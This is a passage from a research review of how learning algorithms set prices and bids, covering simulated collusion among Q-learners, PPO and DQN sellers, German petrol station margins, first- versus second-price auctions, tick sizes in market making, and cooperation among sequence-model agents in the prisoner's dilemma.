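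The 36 per cent is hard to interpret because the share was already 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the Nash level and a price cut could fail without punishment. Even the profitable price cuts typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. A seller learning from its own noisy experience could easily miss gains that small.

Frick also mentions a test in which PPO reached a profit gain above 80 per cent in this duopoly within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. In Deng and colleagues' 2024 study of the same market, the version of PPO that could choose any price had an average profit gain of about −1 per cent after 200,000 periods. Frick's sellers may have lowered their prices later, but the name of the algorithm does not determine the outcome.

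DQN results also vary. Banerjee's DQN sellers reached an index of 0.38, while those in the 2024 comparison reached 0.06 with the same demand.

### What could explain the differences

Deng and colleagues argued in 2024 that PPO avoids getting stuck at high prices mainly because it is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from what its current policy has just done, and it keeps exploring as part of that policy. Tabular Q-learning, DQN and SAC are off-policy and can learn from other behaviour, such as random exploration or old experience.

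No experiment isolates the effect of on-policy learning. The algorithms also differed in learning rate, and tabular Q-learning ran for two million periods with a discount factor of 0.95, while the others ran for 200,000 periods with a discount factor of 0.99. The airline results and Frick's test of PPO are both evidence against a general rule that on-policy learners compete harder.

The tuning may also have mattered. For the deep learning algorithms, Deng and colleagues fixed one seller at the Nash price under logit demand and chose the settings that brought the other seller to that price fastest. This favours settings that lead to competition, and the algorithms turned out most competitive in that same logit market.

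The length of training could matter for a similar reason. In both the airline market and Frick's duopoly, prices fell towards the competitive level before rising. Friedrich and colleagues trained DQN for a million periods in all, five to ten times as long as Deng and colleagues, so the shorter runs may have ended before prices could rise. Nobody has extended those runs to check.

In 2025 the group put more weight on replay memory, the store of past experience that DQN samples at random. They argue that random sampling breaks up the sequence of recent events, which makes a high price harder to stabilise. But they also say DQN charges more than PPO because it relies on old experience, so they use replay to explain both lower and higher prices.

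Friedrich and colleagues varied only the size of the replay memory and found that a larger one led to more collusion. This is evidence against the idea that replay protects competition, at least in their market. They also found more collusion when PPO reused each batch of experience more often, and less when they filled its batches with experience from parallel copies of the market. Consistent with these results, Frick observed that sellers that had learned to punish usually kept doing so until their replay memory contained only identical experiences, which suggests that a varied memory helps preserve the punishment.

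The third explanation is that smooth payoffs make the competitive price easier to learn. Under logit demand, a small price change has a small effect on profit, whereas with identical products it can win or lose the entire market. The idea is plausible, but the three markets also differ in costs, price ranges and equilibria, and the comparison with capacity limits used the wrong Nash price. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of keeping logit demand and gradually lowering the parameter μ to make the products more alike.

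In 2025, Deng and colleagues isolated the effect of seeing a rival's last price. When tabular Q-learners could see only their own last price, prices fell close to the Nash level, which fits the view that these sellers need to observe their rival to sustain high prices. DQN and PPO behaved almost the same with and without the rival's price, so their modest markups probably did not depend on punishing the rival.

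Giving tabular Q-learners a longer memory of both sellers' prices also lowered prices, but this is weaker evidence because the sellers could have tried only a tiny fraction of the entries in their Q-tables. With 15 prices and a three-period memory, each table has about 171 million entries, and the sellers trained for only a million periods.

### Margins at German petrol stations

The best-known study of pricing software in a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), on petrol stations in Germany. The researchers had no record of which stations used such software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt and lasting changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them.

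They mainly compared local duopolies in which one station adopted with those in which both did. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) summarises their finding that margins rose after both stations had adopted, but not when only one had. Frick puts the increase at almost a third when nearby competitors adopted as well. Friedrich and colleagues cite the published version for a figure of 38 per cent without separating the two cases, while Deng and colleagues cite an earlier version for an average increase of 9 per cent per station.

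Margins rose only when both stations adopted the software, which suggests that it changed how they competed. If it had raised margins just by predicting demand better or saving labour, a station that adopted alone should have benefited too.

The increase was gradual and took about two years to appear. Frick notes that the stations changed their prices about once an hour, so two years is about 17,500 simulation periods. His SAC sellers needed 50,000 periods, or about six years, and the Q-learners in the main duopoly experiment needed about a million. If the stations' programs were learning to collude from scratch, they learned faster than nearly all the simulated sellers.

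The delay doesn't show that the programs were learning. Frick notes that the delay also matches Byrne and de Roos's (2019) study of petrol retailers, in which people learned to coordinate. Managers may have needed two years to find settings they liked, or to notice that a rival station no longer responded to price cuts as it used to.

Researchers also can't tell from price data what kind of program set the prices. A Q-learner, a bandit algorithm, a demand model or a fixed rule that matches the rival's price could all produce the same sudden change in pricing. Stations might have bought their programs from the same supplier, which could have trained them together, given them the same instructions or used one customer's data to advise another. In any of those cases the programs would not be independent learners in the sense used here, and some of those arrangements would be cooperative design.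 Researchers would need the code or the suppliers' records to tell these possibilities apart.

Competing sellers could realistically get their pricing software from the same supplier. Deng and colleagues (2025) note that many sellers on Amazon and eBay use third-party pricing software, and that travel sites offer pricing tools to hotels. But Bichler and colleagues cite a count of more than 130 companies offering 185 pricing algorithms in 2021, so rivals may just as well use different ones.

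### Evidence from online retail

Chen and colleagues, cited by Bichler and colleagues, estimated that in 2015 algorithms helped price about a third of roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon. Musolff (2022) later found patterns in automatic price changes there that Lee describes as consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that when some sellers can change their prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them.

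The last result has a simple explanation that requires no learning. A slow seller gains little from cutting its price if it expects a fast rival to match the cut within hours. The fast seller's program could be following a fixed rule that its owner chose deliberately. Higher prices after sellers adopt pricing software therefore do not necessarily show that independent learners have come to collude.

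Some firms have used deep reinforcement learning for pricing. Deng and colleagues describe large field experiments at Alibaba, published by Liu and colleagues in 2019, in which deep reinforcement learning outperformed human pricing. These experiments are evidence that the technology works for a single seller, but they did not examine what happens when rival sellers adopt it too.

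## First-price and second-price auctions with learning bidders

Unlike sellers in a market, bidders in an auction want prices to be low. They all gain if they all bid low, but each is tempted to bid slightly more than the others. In online advertising, software takes a fraction of a second to bid for the chance to show an ad, and the same bidders can compete thousands of times a day. In 2019 Google switched its Ad Manager auctions for display ads from the second-price to the first-price format, so it matters in practice whether learning bidders behave differently in the two formats.

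### Two formats with nearly the same equilibrium

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates both formats with two bidders who always value the item at 1. Bids run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and ties go to either bidder at random. The winner earns 1 minus the price, and the loser earns nothing.

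In a single second-price auction, a bidder can never do better than bidding 0.95, because its own bid decides only whether it wins, and the price is the rival's bid, which is always below 1. In a first-price auction, the best reply to any rival bid below 0.90 is to bid one step more. In either format, it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid 0.95. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) points out that both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium in the first-price auction, because a tie at 0.90 earns 0.05 on average, the same as winning outright at 0.95. Competitive bidders should pay 0.90 or 0.95 in a first-price auction and 0.95 in a second-price one.

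Patient bidders with memory could keep bids lower, but there is little theoretical reason to expect this mainly in first-price auctions. Suppose both bidders bid 0.05 and threaten to bid 0.95 forever if either deviates. By Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas, this threat can sustain the low bids if the discount factor is at least 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. If the bidders instead take turns winning, the thresholds are 0.63 and 0.03 respectively, so collusion is much easier to sustain in the second-price auction.

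### Low bids in the first-price auction only

Banchio and Skrzypacz used memoryless Q-learners, which keep one estimate for each of the 19 bids and so can't carry out such threats. The discount factor γ was 0.99, the learning rate was 0.05, and the initial estimates were optimistic. The exploration rate started at 2.5 per cent and fell so fast that each bidder made only about 125 random bids in a million auctions.

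Over 1,000 runs, average revenue per auction was 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format. The second-price bidders all reached the equilibrium. First-price outcomes varied widely between runs, though the two bidders in a run always settled on equal bids.

When the researchers kept the exploration rate at 0.1 per cent for 100 million auctions, first-price bidders still spent most of their time at low bids, so these bids were not just a result of exploration ending too soon. The bidders moved among several pairs of low bids instead of settling on one, much like the memoryless learners that drifted in and out of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

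The bidders would have earned the most if both had bid 0.05, but a bid that low hardly ever wins while the rival is still trying bids at random, so the bidders soon rate it poorly. In a further experiment, the researchers added bids of zero and below. A bid of 0.05 then won almost 30 per cent of the time against random bids, and the bidders settled on the lowest profitable bids more often.

### Why winning bids come back down

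Suppose both bidders bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. The table shows what one would earn by changing its bid while the other stays at 0.20.

| New bid | Profit, first-price | Profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

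In the first-price auction, only the seven bids from 0.25 to 0.55 earn more than 0.40, while in the second-price auction all 15 higher bids earn 0.80. A randomly chosen bid therefore improves the payoff 37 per cent of the time in the first-price auction and 79 per cent in the second-price auction. First-price bidders may stay at low bids because they rarely find a profitable deviation.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation and found that it was not the main one. The results hardly changed when they let bidders explore only one step above or below their current bid, which made one of the two possible deviations profitable in both formats.

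They also tested whether second-price bidders compete because they have a dominant strategy, by making the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids. Bidding 0.95 is no longer dominant once the winner pays any part of its own bid. Bidders still always reached the competitive outcome when the weight on the winning bid was small, and low bids became more common only gradually as that weight increased.

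The favoured explanation concerns what happens after one bidder outbids the other. Suppose one bidder moves up to 0.55 while its rival stays at 0.20. In the second-price auction, the higher bidder earns 0.80, as it would with any other winning bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid. The rival must bid at least 0.55 to win anything, and bids ratchet upwards. In the first-price auction, the winner earns only 0.45 by bidding 0.55 and can learn that bidding 0.25 earns 0.75. The two bidders therefore tend to meet again at a lower bid than in the second-price auction.

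To check this, the researchers had bidders sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the best. Bids then tended to settle below the equilibrium in both formats. This is suggestive, but a rule that favors low bids would probably lower them whatever had caused the original difference.

Out-of-date estimates can bring bids down further. With γ = 0.99, tying at 0.20 forever is worth 0.40/(1 − 0.99) = 40, and tying at 0.25 is worth 37.5. If one bidder moves to 0.25 and the other loses 20 auctions in a row at 0.20, a learning rate of 0.05 lowers the loser's estimate for 0.20 only from 40 to about 39.6. If the loser then moves to 0.25 as well, both bidders' estimates for 0.25 drift down towards 37.5 until 0.20 looks better again. Getting back to a tie at 0.20 still takes some luck, since a bidder that returns alone loses every auction.

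A low discount factor weakens this effect. With γ = 0.25, a tie is worth 0.53 at a bid of 0.20 and 0.50 at a bid of 0.25, so two losses are enough to lower the estimated value of bidding 0.20 below that of a tie at 0.25. This fits a result with three bidders, who had more trouble keeping bids low when γ was 0.99 but managed it again when γ was 0.999.

### Telling bidders what they needed to bid

When Google changed its auction format, it also began to tell bidders the minimum bid that would have won. From this number, a bidder can work out what any other bid would have earned. With a higher bid, the bidder would have won and paid the amount bid, and with a lower one, the bidder would have earned nothing. Sellers in a market rarely know this much about what they would have earned at other prices.

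Banchio and Skrzypacz gave this information to first-price bidders, which used it to update their estimates for all 19 bids after every auction (the synchronous updating described earlier). In 500 runs, bids rose almost to the competitive level, mostly stopping at 0.90.

Suppose both bidders have moved from 0.20 to 0.25. Without the information, each keeps its old, high estimate for 0.20. With it, each bidder learns after every auction that 0.20 would have earned nothing and that 0.30 would have earned 0.70, compared with the average of 0.375 it gets from tying. Its estimate for 0.20 drops below its estimate for 0.30, so it tries 0.30 next. The same comparison pushes bids up one step at a time until they reach 0.90, where another step no longer raises profit.

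Patience, represented by γ, stops mattering when a bidder updates every estimate at once. Each estimate moves towards the profit from that bid plus γ times the value of the best bid. With simultaneous updates, the second term is the same for every bid, so it cancels out when bids are compared. Once differences in the initial estimates have faded, the ranking depends only on what each bid would have earned in recent auctions.

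The researchers warn that the information could backfire if bidders used it to remember recent bids, because they could then learn to punish rivals or take turns winning. The bidders in the study had no memory, so they could not do this.

### How much depends on the learner

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low first-price bids with the original settings, then changed the learners. With a discount factor of 0.25, bids came closer to the equilibrium. Bidders with initial estimates of zero and a constant exploration rate reached the equilibrium, while those with optimistic initial estimates and the same exploration rate kept returning to low bids. They suggest that high initial estimates make low bids more stable. In terms of the example above, a low bid that has never won has an estimate near zero, so a bidder has no reason to go back to it.

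Revenue also rose when the two Q-learners had different settings. A Q-learner bidding against EXP3, which shifts probability towards bids that have earned more, eventually reached the equilibrium. Two EXP3 bidders reached it quickly. Most other pairs of bandit algorithms also reached the equilibrium. The exceptions were some Q-learners paired with UCB or ε-greedy bandits.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied ten settings at once in 1,024 runs with Q-learners that valued the item at 1. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference that was not significant. Going from two to four bidders raised revenue by 21 per cent of the average.

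This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because many of these runs had features that encourage competition. Half had four bidders, half had a discount factor of zero, and half had a reserve price of 0.5, below which the seller rejects all bids. But Rawat's estimates imply that first-price revenue is only about 0.02 lower even for two patient bidders that update only the bid they have just made.

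Two other differences may matter. Rawat's bidders began by bidding entirely at random and explored for most of the run, so their initial estimates had less influence. They could also bid 1, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had deliberately ruled out. If one bidder in a second-price auction bids 1, the other can't gain by raising its bid, because winning would cost it the item's full value. The low bidder can therefore stay at 0.10, and the seller then receives only 0.10. Such equilibria could help explain why second-price revenue was well below 0.95.

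Rawat's results also cast doubt on the benefit of feedback. Revenue was lower when bidders updated their estimates for every bid than when they updated only one, by about 0.03 in first-price auctions and 0.11 in second-price auctions. The drop in second-price auctions may again come from equilibria with a bid of 1, but that can't explain the drop in first-price auctions. When bidders remembered the last winning bid, revenue was slightly higher if values were constant and lower if bidders had private information, so the warning about memory remains plausible.

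### Private values and other goals

An advertiser usually values some users more than others and doesn't know what its rivals would pay. In a first-price auction, a bidder has to bid less than its value to make a profit, so low bids alone are not a sign of collusion. Suppose three bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. With no reserve price, each bids two-thirds of its value in the first-price equilibrium and its full value in the second-price equilibrium. Average revenue is 0.5 in both formats.

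Bichler and colleagues tested EXP3 in this setting, with a small reserve price and a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible value. After ten million auctions, three bidders had learned to bid close to the equilibrium, and revenue was about the same in the two formats.

The revenue gap returned when bidders maximised their return on investment, which is profit divided by price. Advertisers often hire a firm to spend a fixed budget for them and judge the firm by this measure. In a second-price auction, such a bidder should still bid its full value. In a first-price auction, it should bid less than a profit-maximising bidder, because a lower price both raises profit and reduces the amount profit is divided by. With two bidders and a reserve price of 0.05, the researchers' formula gives an equilibrium bid of 0.25 for a bidder with a value of 1, compared with 0.50 for a profit-maximising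 bidder. First-price revenue can therefore be low even if the bidders compete fully. EXP3 bidders also learned this equilibrium, and the gap narrowed as the number of bidders grew.

Other learners produced a revenue gap even when they maximised ordinary profit. Rawat tested two contextual bandits, which choose bids using information such as a private signal of the item's value. Theory predicts that first-price and second-price auctions raise equal revenue in that setting. First-price revenue was instead lower, by about 21 per cent of the average with LinUCB, a version of UCB, and by about 9 per cent with Thompson sampling, which picks the bid that looks best under randomly drawn estimates.

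The gap reversed when bidders used budget-pacing programs, which raise or lower all their bids to spend a budget at a steady rate. According to Rawat, these are the main kind of bidding software on large advertising platforms. First-price revenue was higher by about 9 per cent of the average with one pacing method and 25 per cent with another. This advantage was mostly in runs with generous budgets. With tight budgets, the spending limit largely determined what bidders paid in either format.

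### Separating the format from the algorithm

The Q-learners in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations bid very low in the first-price auction because the format lets a winner gain by lowering its bid and the algorithm keeps bidders acting on out-of-date estimates. Neither is enough alone, since EXP3 bidders reach the equilibrium in the same auction and the same Q-learners compete fully in the second-price auction.

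The second-price format protects the seller against a wider range of algorithms than the first-price format does. On Banchio and Skrzypacz's grid of bids, a bid of 0.95 earns strictly more than a bid of 0.05 whatever the rival does. Once both bidders have given up 0.05, a bid of 0.95 also earns more than 0.10 against every remaining bid, and repeating this step eliminates each higher bid in turn until only 0.95 is left. Nisan and Zerah's theorem applies to domination-avoiding learners, which rarely choose an action that a single alternative has almost always beaten. It therefore implies that these learners bid competitively in the second-price auction.

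In the first-price auction this process never starts. Against a rival bidding 0.95, only a bid of 0.95 earns anything, but against a rival bidding 0.05, that bid earns less than any other. So no bid is better than another in every case, and the theorem does not rule out low bids.

Narrower classes of algorithms do have guarantees in first-price auctions. Mean-based algorithms, such as EXP3, rarely choose a bid whose average past profit is clearly below another bid's. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Deng and others (a different group from the one that compared pricing algorithms) that mean-based bidders reach the equilibrium when at least two of them share the highest value.

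Learners that minimise internal regret, the gain they missed by not replacing one particular bid with another, also bid competitively on average. Over time their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no bidder could gain from such a replacement. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts an earlier result that the highest-value bidder then wins and pays no less than the second-highest value minus two bid steps. If two bidders each value the item at 1 and bids are in steps of 0.05, the price is at least 0.90. As in pricing games, low external regret does not guarantee competitive bidding, and Nisan and Zerah cite earlier work in which bidders with low external regret colluded in auctions.

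## Tick size and the number of available prices

In the first-price auction, both bidders bidding 0.90 was an equilibrium only because bids moved in steps of 0.05. If 0.91 had been allowed, either bidder would have gained by switching to it. The tick size, the smallest step between two permitted prices or bids, matters in pricing experiments too, because researchers usually give sellers a short list of prices. A coarse grid can make a price above the usual Nash price an equilibrium of a single round, and it also changes what the sellers learn.

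### An equilibrium one step above cost

In the earlier market with identical products and no costs, customers buy 1 − p units at price p. If sellers could choose any price, both would charge 0 in equilibrium, because at any higher price a seller could win the whole market with a tiny price cut. With 15 evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1, the smallest possible cut is 1/14, or about 0.071. The following calculation shows how this minimum affects the incentive to undercut.

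| Price both sellers charge | Profit of each | Profit from undercutting by one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.071 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.066 |
| 0.214 | 0.084 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 (monopoly) | 0.125 | 0.245 |

When both sellers charge 0.071, a seller can undercut only by giving its product away, and if it raises its price it sells nothing. Both charging 0.071 is therefore an equilibrium, as is both charging 0. The equilibrium at 0.071 has a profit gain of 27 per cent and an index of 0.14, which counts as collusive under Deng and colleagues' threshold of 0.05. On this range, a grid needs at least 42 prices before the index of the equilibrium one step above 0 falls below 0.05.

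Learners do end up at such equilibria, as the memoryless sellers in Calvano and colleagues' 2023 experiment did.

The effect is smaller under logit demand. On the 15-price grid of the main duopoly experiment, the one-round equilibria, calculated from the demand formula, are at prices of about 1.466 and 1.505. Their indices are −0.01 and 0.07, so the grid's effect on the equilibrium explains very little of an average index near 0.67.

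### What a finer grid does to learning

A coarse grid also makes undercutting less rewarding at low prices. When both sellers charge 0.143, only one undercut is profitable on the 15-price grid, and it raises profit by 8 per cent. On a grid ten times finer, ten undercuts are profitable, and the best raises profit by 92 per cent. A seller exploring at random would find a profitable undercut about equally often on either grid, but it is much more likely to detect the larger gain.

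Fewer prices also mean fewer states, so sellers visit each state more often and can learn better responses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expected finer grids to weaken coordination for this reason. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners at each of four grid sizes in the logit duopoly, keeping the price range fixed and training every pair for two million periods. The last two columns are calculated from their design.

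| Available prices | Average collusion index | Entries in each Q-table | Average updates per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 | 3,375 | 593 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 125,000 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 |

The index fell as predicted, but the sweep can't show how much of the fall came from the smaller tick. Because the training length was fixed, a finer grid also meant less training for each table entry. At 200 prices, a seller never updates at least three quarters of its table. It would need about 4.7 billion periods to get as much training per entry as a seller with 15 prices.

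The results at 100 and 200 prices may hardly reflect learning. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.13 with 15 prices but below 0.003 on these two grids, so every pair had almost the same result. The initial estimates could explain this. If they were the ones Calvano and colleagues used, an untrained seller would prefer a price of about 1.58, the best price against a rival pricing at random. That price has an index of about 0.23, almost the same as the sellers' average. The finding that prices stay above the Nash price even on the finest grid is therefore weak evidence about what well-trained sellers would do.

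### Market makers and the gap between two spreads

In financial markets, exchanges and regulators set the tick size. Market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell an asset, earn the spread between their two prices. As Han (2021) recounts in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, US shares usually used to trade in steps of one eighth of a dollar. In 1994, Christie and Schultz found that Nasdaq market makers avoided odd eighths in 70 of 100 actively traded shares, which kept their spreads at $0.25 or more. Several market makers started using odd eighths as soon as newspapers reported this. Brokerage firms later paid about $900 million to settle a lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

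Those market makers were people, and some were reportedly harassed for breaking the pattern. Han asked whether independent Q-learners could keep spreads wide without communication. In the simplest version, two memoryless learners each choose one of two spreads. The learner with the lower spread wins the whole order, and they split it if their spreads are equal.

| Available spreads | Both choose the higher | One undercuts | Both choose the lower | Game |
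|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.4 each | 0.1 and 0 | 0.05 each | Stag Hunt |
| 0.41 and 0.8 | 0.4 each | 0.41 and 0 | 0.205 each | Prisoner's dilemma |

Undercutting is profitable only if the lower spread is more than half the higher one. If the only available spreads are 0.1 and 0.8, both makers choosing 0.8 is an equilibrium of a single round, so they can sustain it without patience or punishment. A finer grid would include a spread between 0.4 and 0.8, which would make undercutting profitable.

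The learners were more likely to choose a spread the higher they estimated its value, and a temperature setting controlled how random their choices were. In the Stag Hunt, learners that started with equal estimates ended up choosing a spread of 0.8 about 94 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and practically always at a temperature of 0.01. When they started out favouring a spread of 0.1 and their learning rate fell quickly, they stayed at that spread.

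In the prisoner's dilemma, at a temperature of 0.01, 8 of 10 runs that started from equal estimates reached the lower spread. But when the learners initially favoured the higher spread, 8 of 10 runs stayed there, although undercutting would have gained a learner 0.01. That gain was so small that a slight advantage in the starting estimates was enough to hide it.

Han also tried ten spreads from 0.1 to 1.0. The only pure equilibrium was for both makers to choose 0.1, yet at a temperature of 0.1 they chose 0.3 most often, about 17 per cent of the time, and 0.1 only 9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of cooperation. Purely random choice would give each spread 10 per cent, so the makers were still choosing very randomly, and a spread of 0.3 earns more than 0.1 against such a rival. In another version with four spreads on each side, the makers chose the lowest spreads more than 99 per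 cent of the time when the temperature was lowered to 0.01.

### Why a smaller tick does not always lower the price

Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, analyse a similar market for any tick size. Each market maker chooses how far above the asset's mid-price to offer it for sale. Making a trade costs nothing, and less efficient competitors cap the offer at 2. The lowest offer is the most likely to win the order but doesn't always win, for instance because orders reach the exchange with random delays. A maker offering a against a rival offering b earns on average

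a × exp(−μa) / [exp(−μa) + exp(−μb)],

where a higher μ makes the lowest offer more certain to win. If makers could choose any offer, two of them would both choose 2/μ in equilibrium, provided μ is above 1. With a tick of size t, both choosing the same permitted offer a is an equilibrium if

2t/(exp(μt) − 1) ≤ a ≤ 2t/(1 − exp(−μt)).

These bounds are exactly two ticks apart, so they converge to 2/μ as the tick shrinks. But the equilibria must lie on the grid, and they do not fall steadily. The table shows the formula's results for μ = 2, where the equilibrium without a grid is 1.

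| Tick size | Upper bound | Lowest equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.81 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 1.27 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1/10 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.1 |

With a tick of 1, two makers that both offer 2 earn 1 each, and undercutting to 1 would earn only 0.88. Halving the tick lets a maker undercut to 1.5 and earn 1.10, so both offering 2 is no longer an equilibrium. But cutting the tick from 2/3 to 1/2 raises both the lowest and the highest equilibrium, because the smaller tick removes the offers of 0.67 and 1.33 from the grid. Cartea and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that a smaller tick lowers the cap on the makers' profits but not necessarily the profits themselves.

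The cap also depends on the algorithm. For symmetric two-player games, Cartea and colleagues prove that several learning algorithms, including EXP3 and Q-learners that update all their estimates at once, reach an equilibrium of the single-round game under suitable conditions. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start. Cartea and colleagues call the higher ones tacit collusion, although no maker needs to punish another to sustain them. They find that a smaller tick slows learning and makes offers above the equilibrium without a price grid more likely, but limits how far above it these offers can be.

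Ordinary memoryless Q-learners often ended up with prices above even the highest equilibrium price. One market maker typically earned less than the other and failed to switch to a better offer. Like the sellers locked into high prices, it may be relying on an estimate it never corrects, and a smaller tick does not change that.

Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, prove a stronger guarantee for learners that minimise internal regret. In their model, the learners are market makers that set both a buying and a selling price, and only the trader knows the asset's value. Under an additional condition on how that value varies, the makers' average behaviour approaches the competitive equilibrium as the tick size shrinks towards zero.

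The model also shows why a wide spread isn't necessarily a markup. Suppose the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Traders buy when it is above 0.5 and sell when it is below, so competitive market makers must sell at 0.75 and buy at 0.25 to break even. Halving the range of possible values would halve the competitive spread.

Noisy feedback can also widen spreads. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) found that Q-learning market makers charged a larger markup over the competitive price when they received noisier feedback about the average payoff of their actions.

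Evidence from real exchanges is also mixed, though it covers all traders, not just learning programs. *Tick Size Wars* reports that trading costs fell when some exchanges reduced their tick sizes to compete with others. Market quality improved most for shares whose spreads the old tick had kept artificially wide. But Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec (2022) conclude in *When Bigger is Better* that extremely small ticks harm market quality by encouraging undercutting. When the tick is tiny, a trader can get ahead of an existing offer without giving buyers a meaningfully better price.

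### Fees that reward undercutting

Exchange fees can also change the incentive to undercut. Under the maker-taker model, used by more than half of US national exchanges, an exchange pays market makers a rebate for each share they trade and charges a fee to the investors who accept their offers. A maker that undercuts its rival trades more shares and so collects more rebates.

*Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (Han, 2022) tested this with two Q-learners that observed the average spread in the market. Each chose to place most of its offers one, two, three or four ticks from the mid-price on each side. The investors' fee was 0.05 ticks higher than the rebate, and wider spreads attracted fewer orders. The table shows what investors paid on average, including the fee, in ticks from the mid-price.

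| Discount factor | No fees | Rebate 0.1 | Rebate 0.2 | Rebate 0.3 | Rebate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.16 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.16 | – | – | – |
| 0.95 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 1.26 | 1.35 | – |
| 0.99 | 1.89 | 2.00 | 2.09 | – | 1.57 |

Without fees, quoting two ticks on both sides was both a single-round equilibrium and the best joint outcome, so the makers faced no dilemma. A rebate of 0.1 made it profitable to undercut to one tick. Impatient makers undercut, but makers with a discount factor of 0.95 still quoted two ticks in 80 per cent of runs. At a discount factor of 0.99, investors paid more with a rebate of 0.1 or 0.2 than with no fees.

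The tick size helps explain why a small rebate can backfire. Makers can narrow their quotes only by a whole tick. If the rebate is too small to make that worthwhile, the quotes don't change and investors pay the fee on top. Once the makers have reached the lowest quote, a larger rebate only adds to the cost, as it did when the rebate rose from 0.2 to 0.3 at a discount factor of 0.95.

The patient makers that kept quoting two ticks despite the rebate may have learned to respond to undercutting, since they could observe its effect on the average spread. Han did not test for punishment and calls the result cooperation rather than collusion.

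Adding market makers lowered the price investors paid, even without a rebate. Investors paid 1.88 ticks with four makers, 1.06 with six and 1.00 with eight. The market in these runs grew in proportion to the number of makers, so potential orders per maker stayed about the same, and the lower prices did not come from dividing the same orders among more makers.

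## Sequence models and language models that adapt during play

The learners described so far change slowly. A Q-learner may need a million rounds to correct its estimates, and its behaviour hardly changes over a hundred. A sequence model is a neural network that reads a whole history and predicts or chooses what comes next. It can change its behaviour in the middle of a game without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning. Large language models, which are sequence models trained mainly on text, can adapt in the same way when their instructions include a record of past play.

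### A training pool of varied partners

Sequence models that trained only against each other learned to defect, but Weis and colleagues found that the same agents learn to cooperate if they also train against many other partners. Their prisoner's dilemma lasts 100 rounds, with R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. A learner plays half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consists of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner isn't told which kind of partner it has.

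The researchers tried two learning algorithms that maximise only the agent's own reward. One, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is related to PPO but has no clipping. The researchers developed the other, Predictive Policy Improvement, themselves. It trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in recorded games, uses that network to simulate the next 15 rounds, and shifts probability towards the move with the higher estimated value. Over ten training runs, agents of both kinds converged to cooperation.

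Two changes to the set-up led to mutual defection instead. In the first, the researchers removed the fixed strategies. In the second, they kept the varied partners but identified each one at the start of the game, giving the learner either the fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a signal that it faced another learner. The second result is more informative because these learners had just as much varied experience and lacked only a reason to work out from the partner's moves how to respond. The first result is harder to interpret for the researchers' own method, because they also replaced the games used to pretrain its network with random moves.

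Pavlov can't be sustaining the cooperation. By the formula given earlier, it is an equilibrium only if γ is above (T − R)/(R − P). That ratio is 1 in this game, and γ can't exceed 1.

### How extortion could lead to cooperation

Weis and colleagues favour an explanation that depends on extortion, a type of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extorting player makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps the larger share of the gain. In this game, for example, an extorter might always defect after its partner defects and cooperate 80 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates.

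| How often the partner cooperates | How often the extorter cooperates | Partner's average payoff | Extorter's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Always | 80% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 and gains an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the next round. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, although it earns only half as much as the extorter. The extorter earns more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

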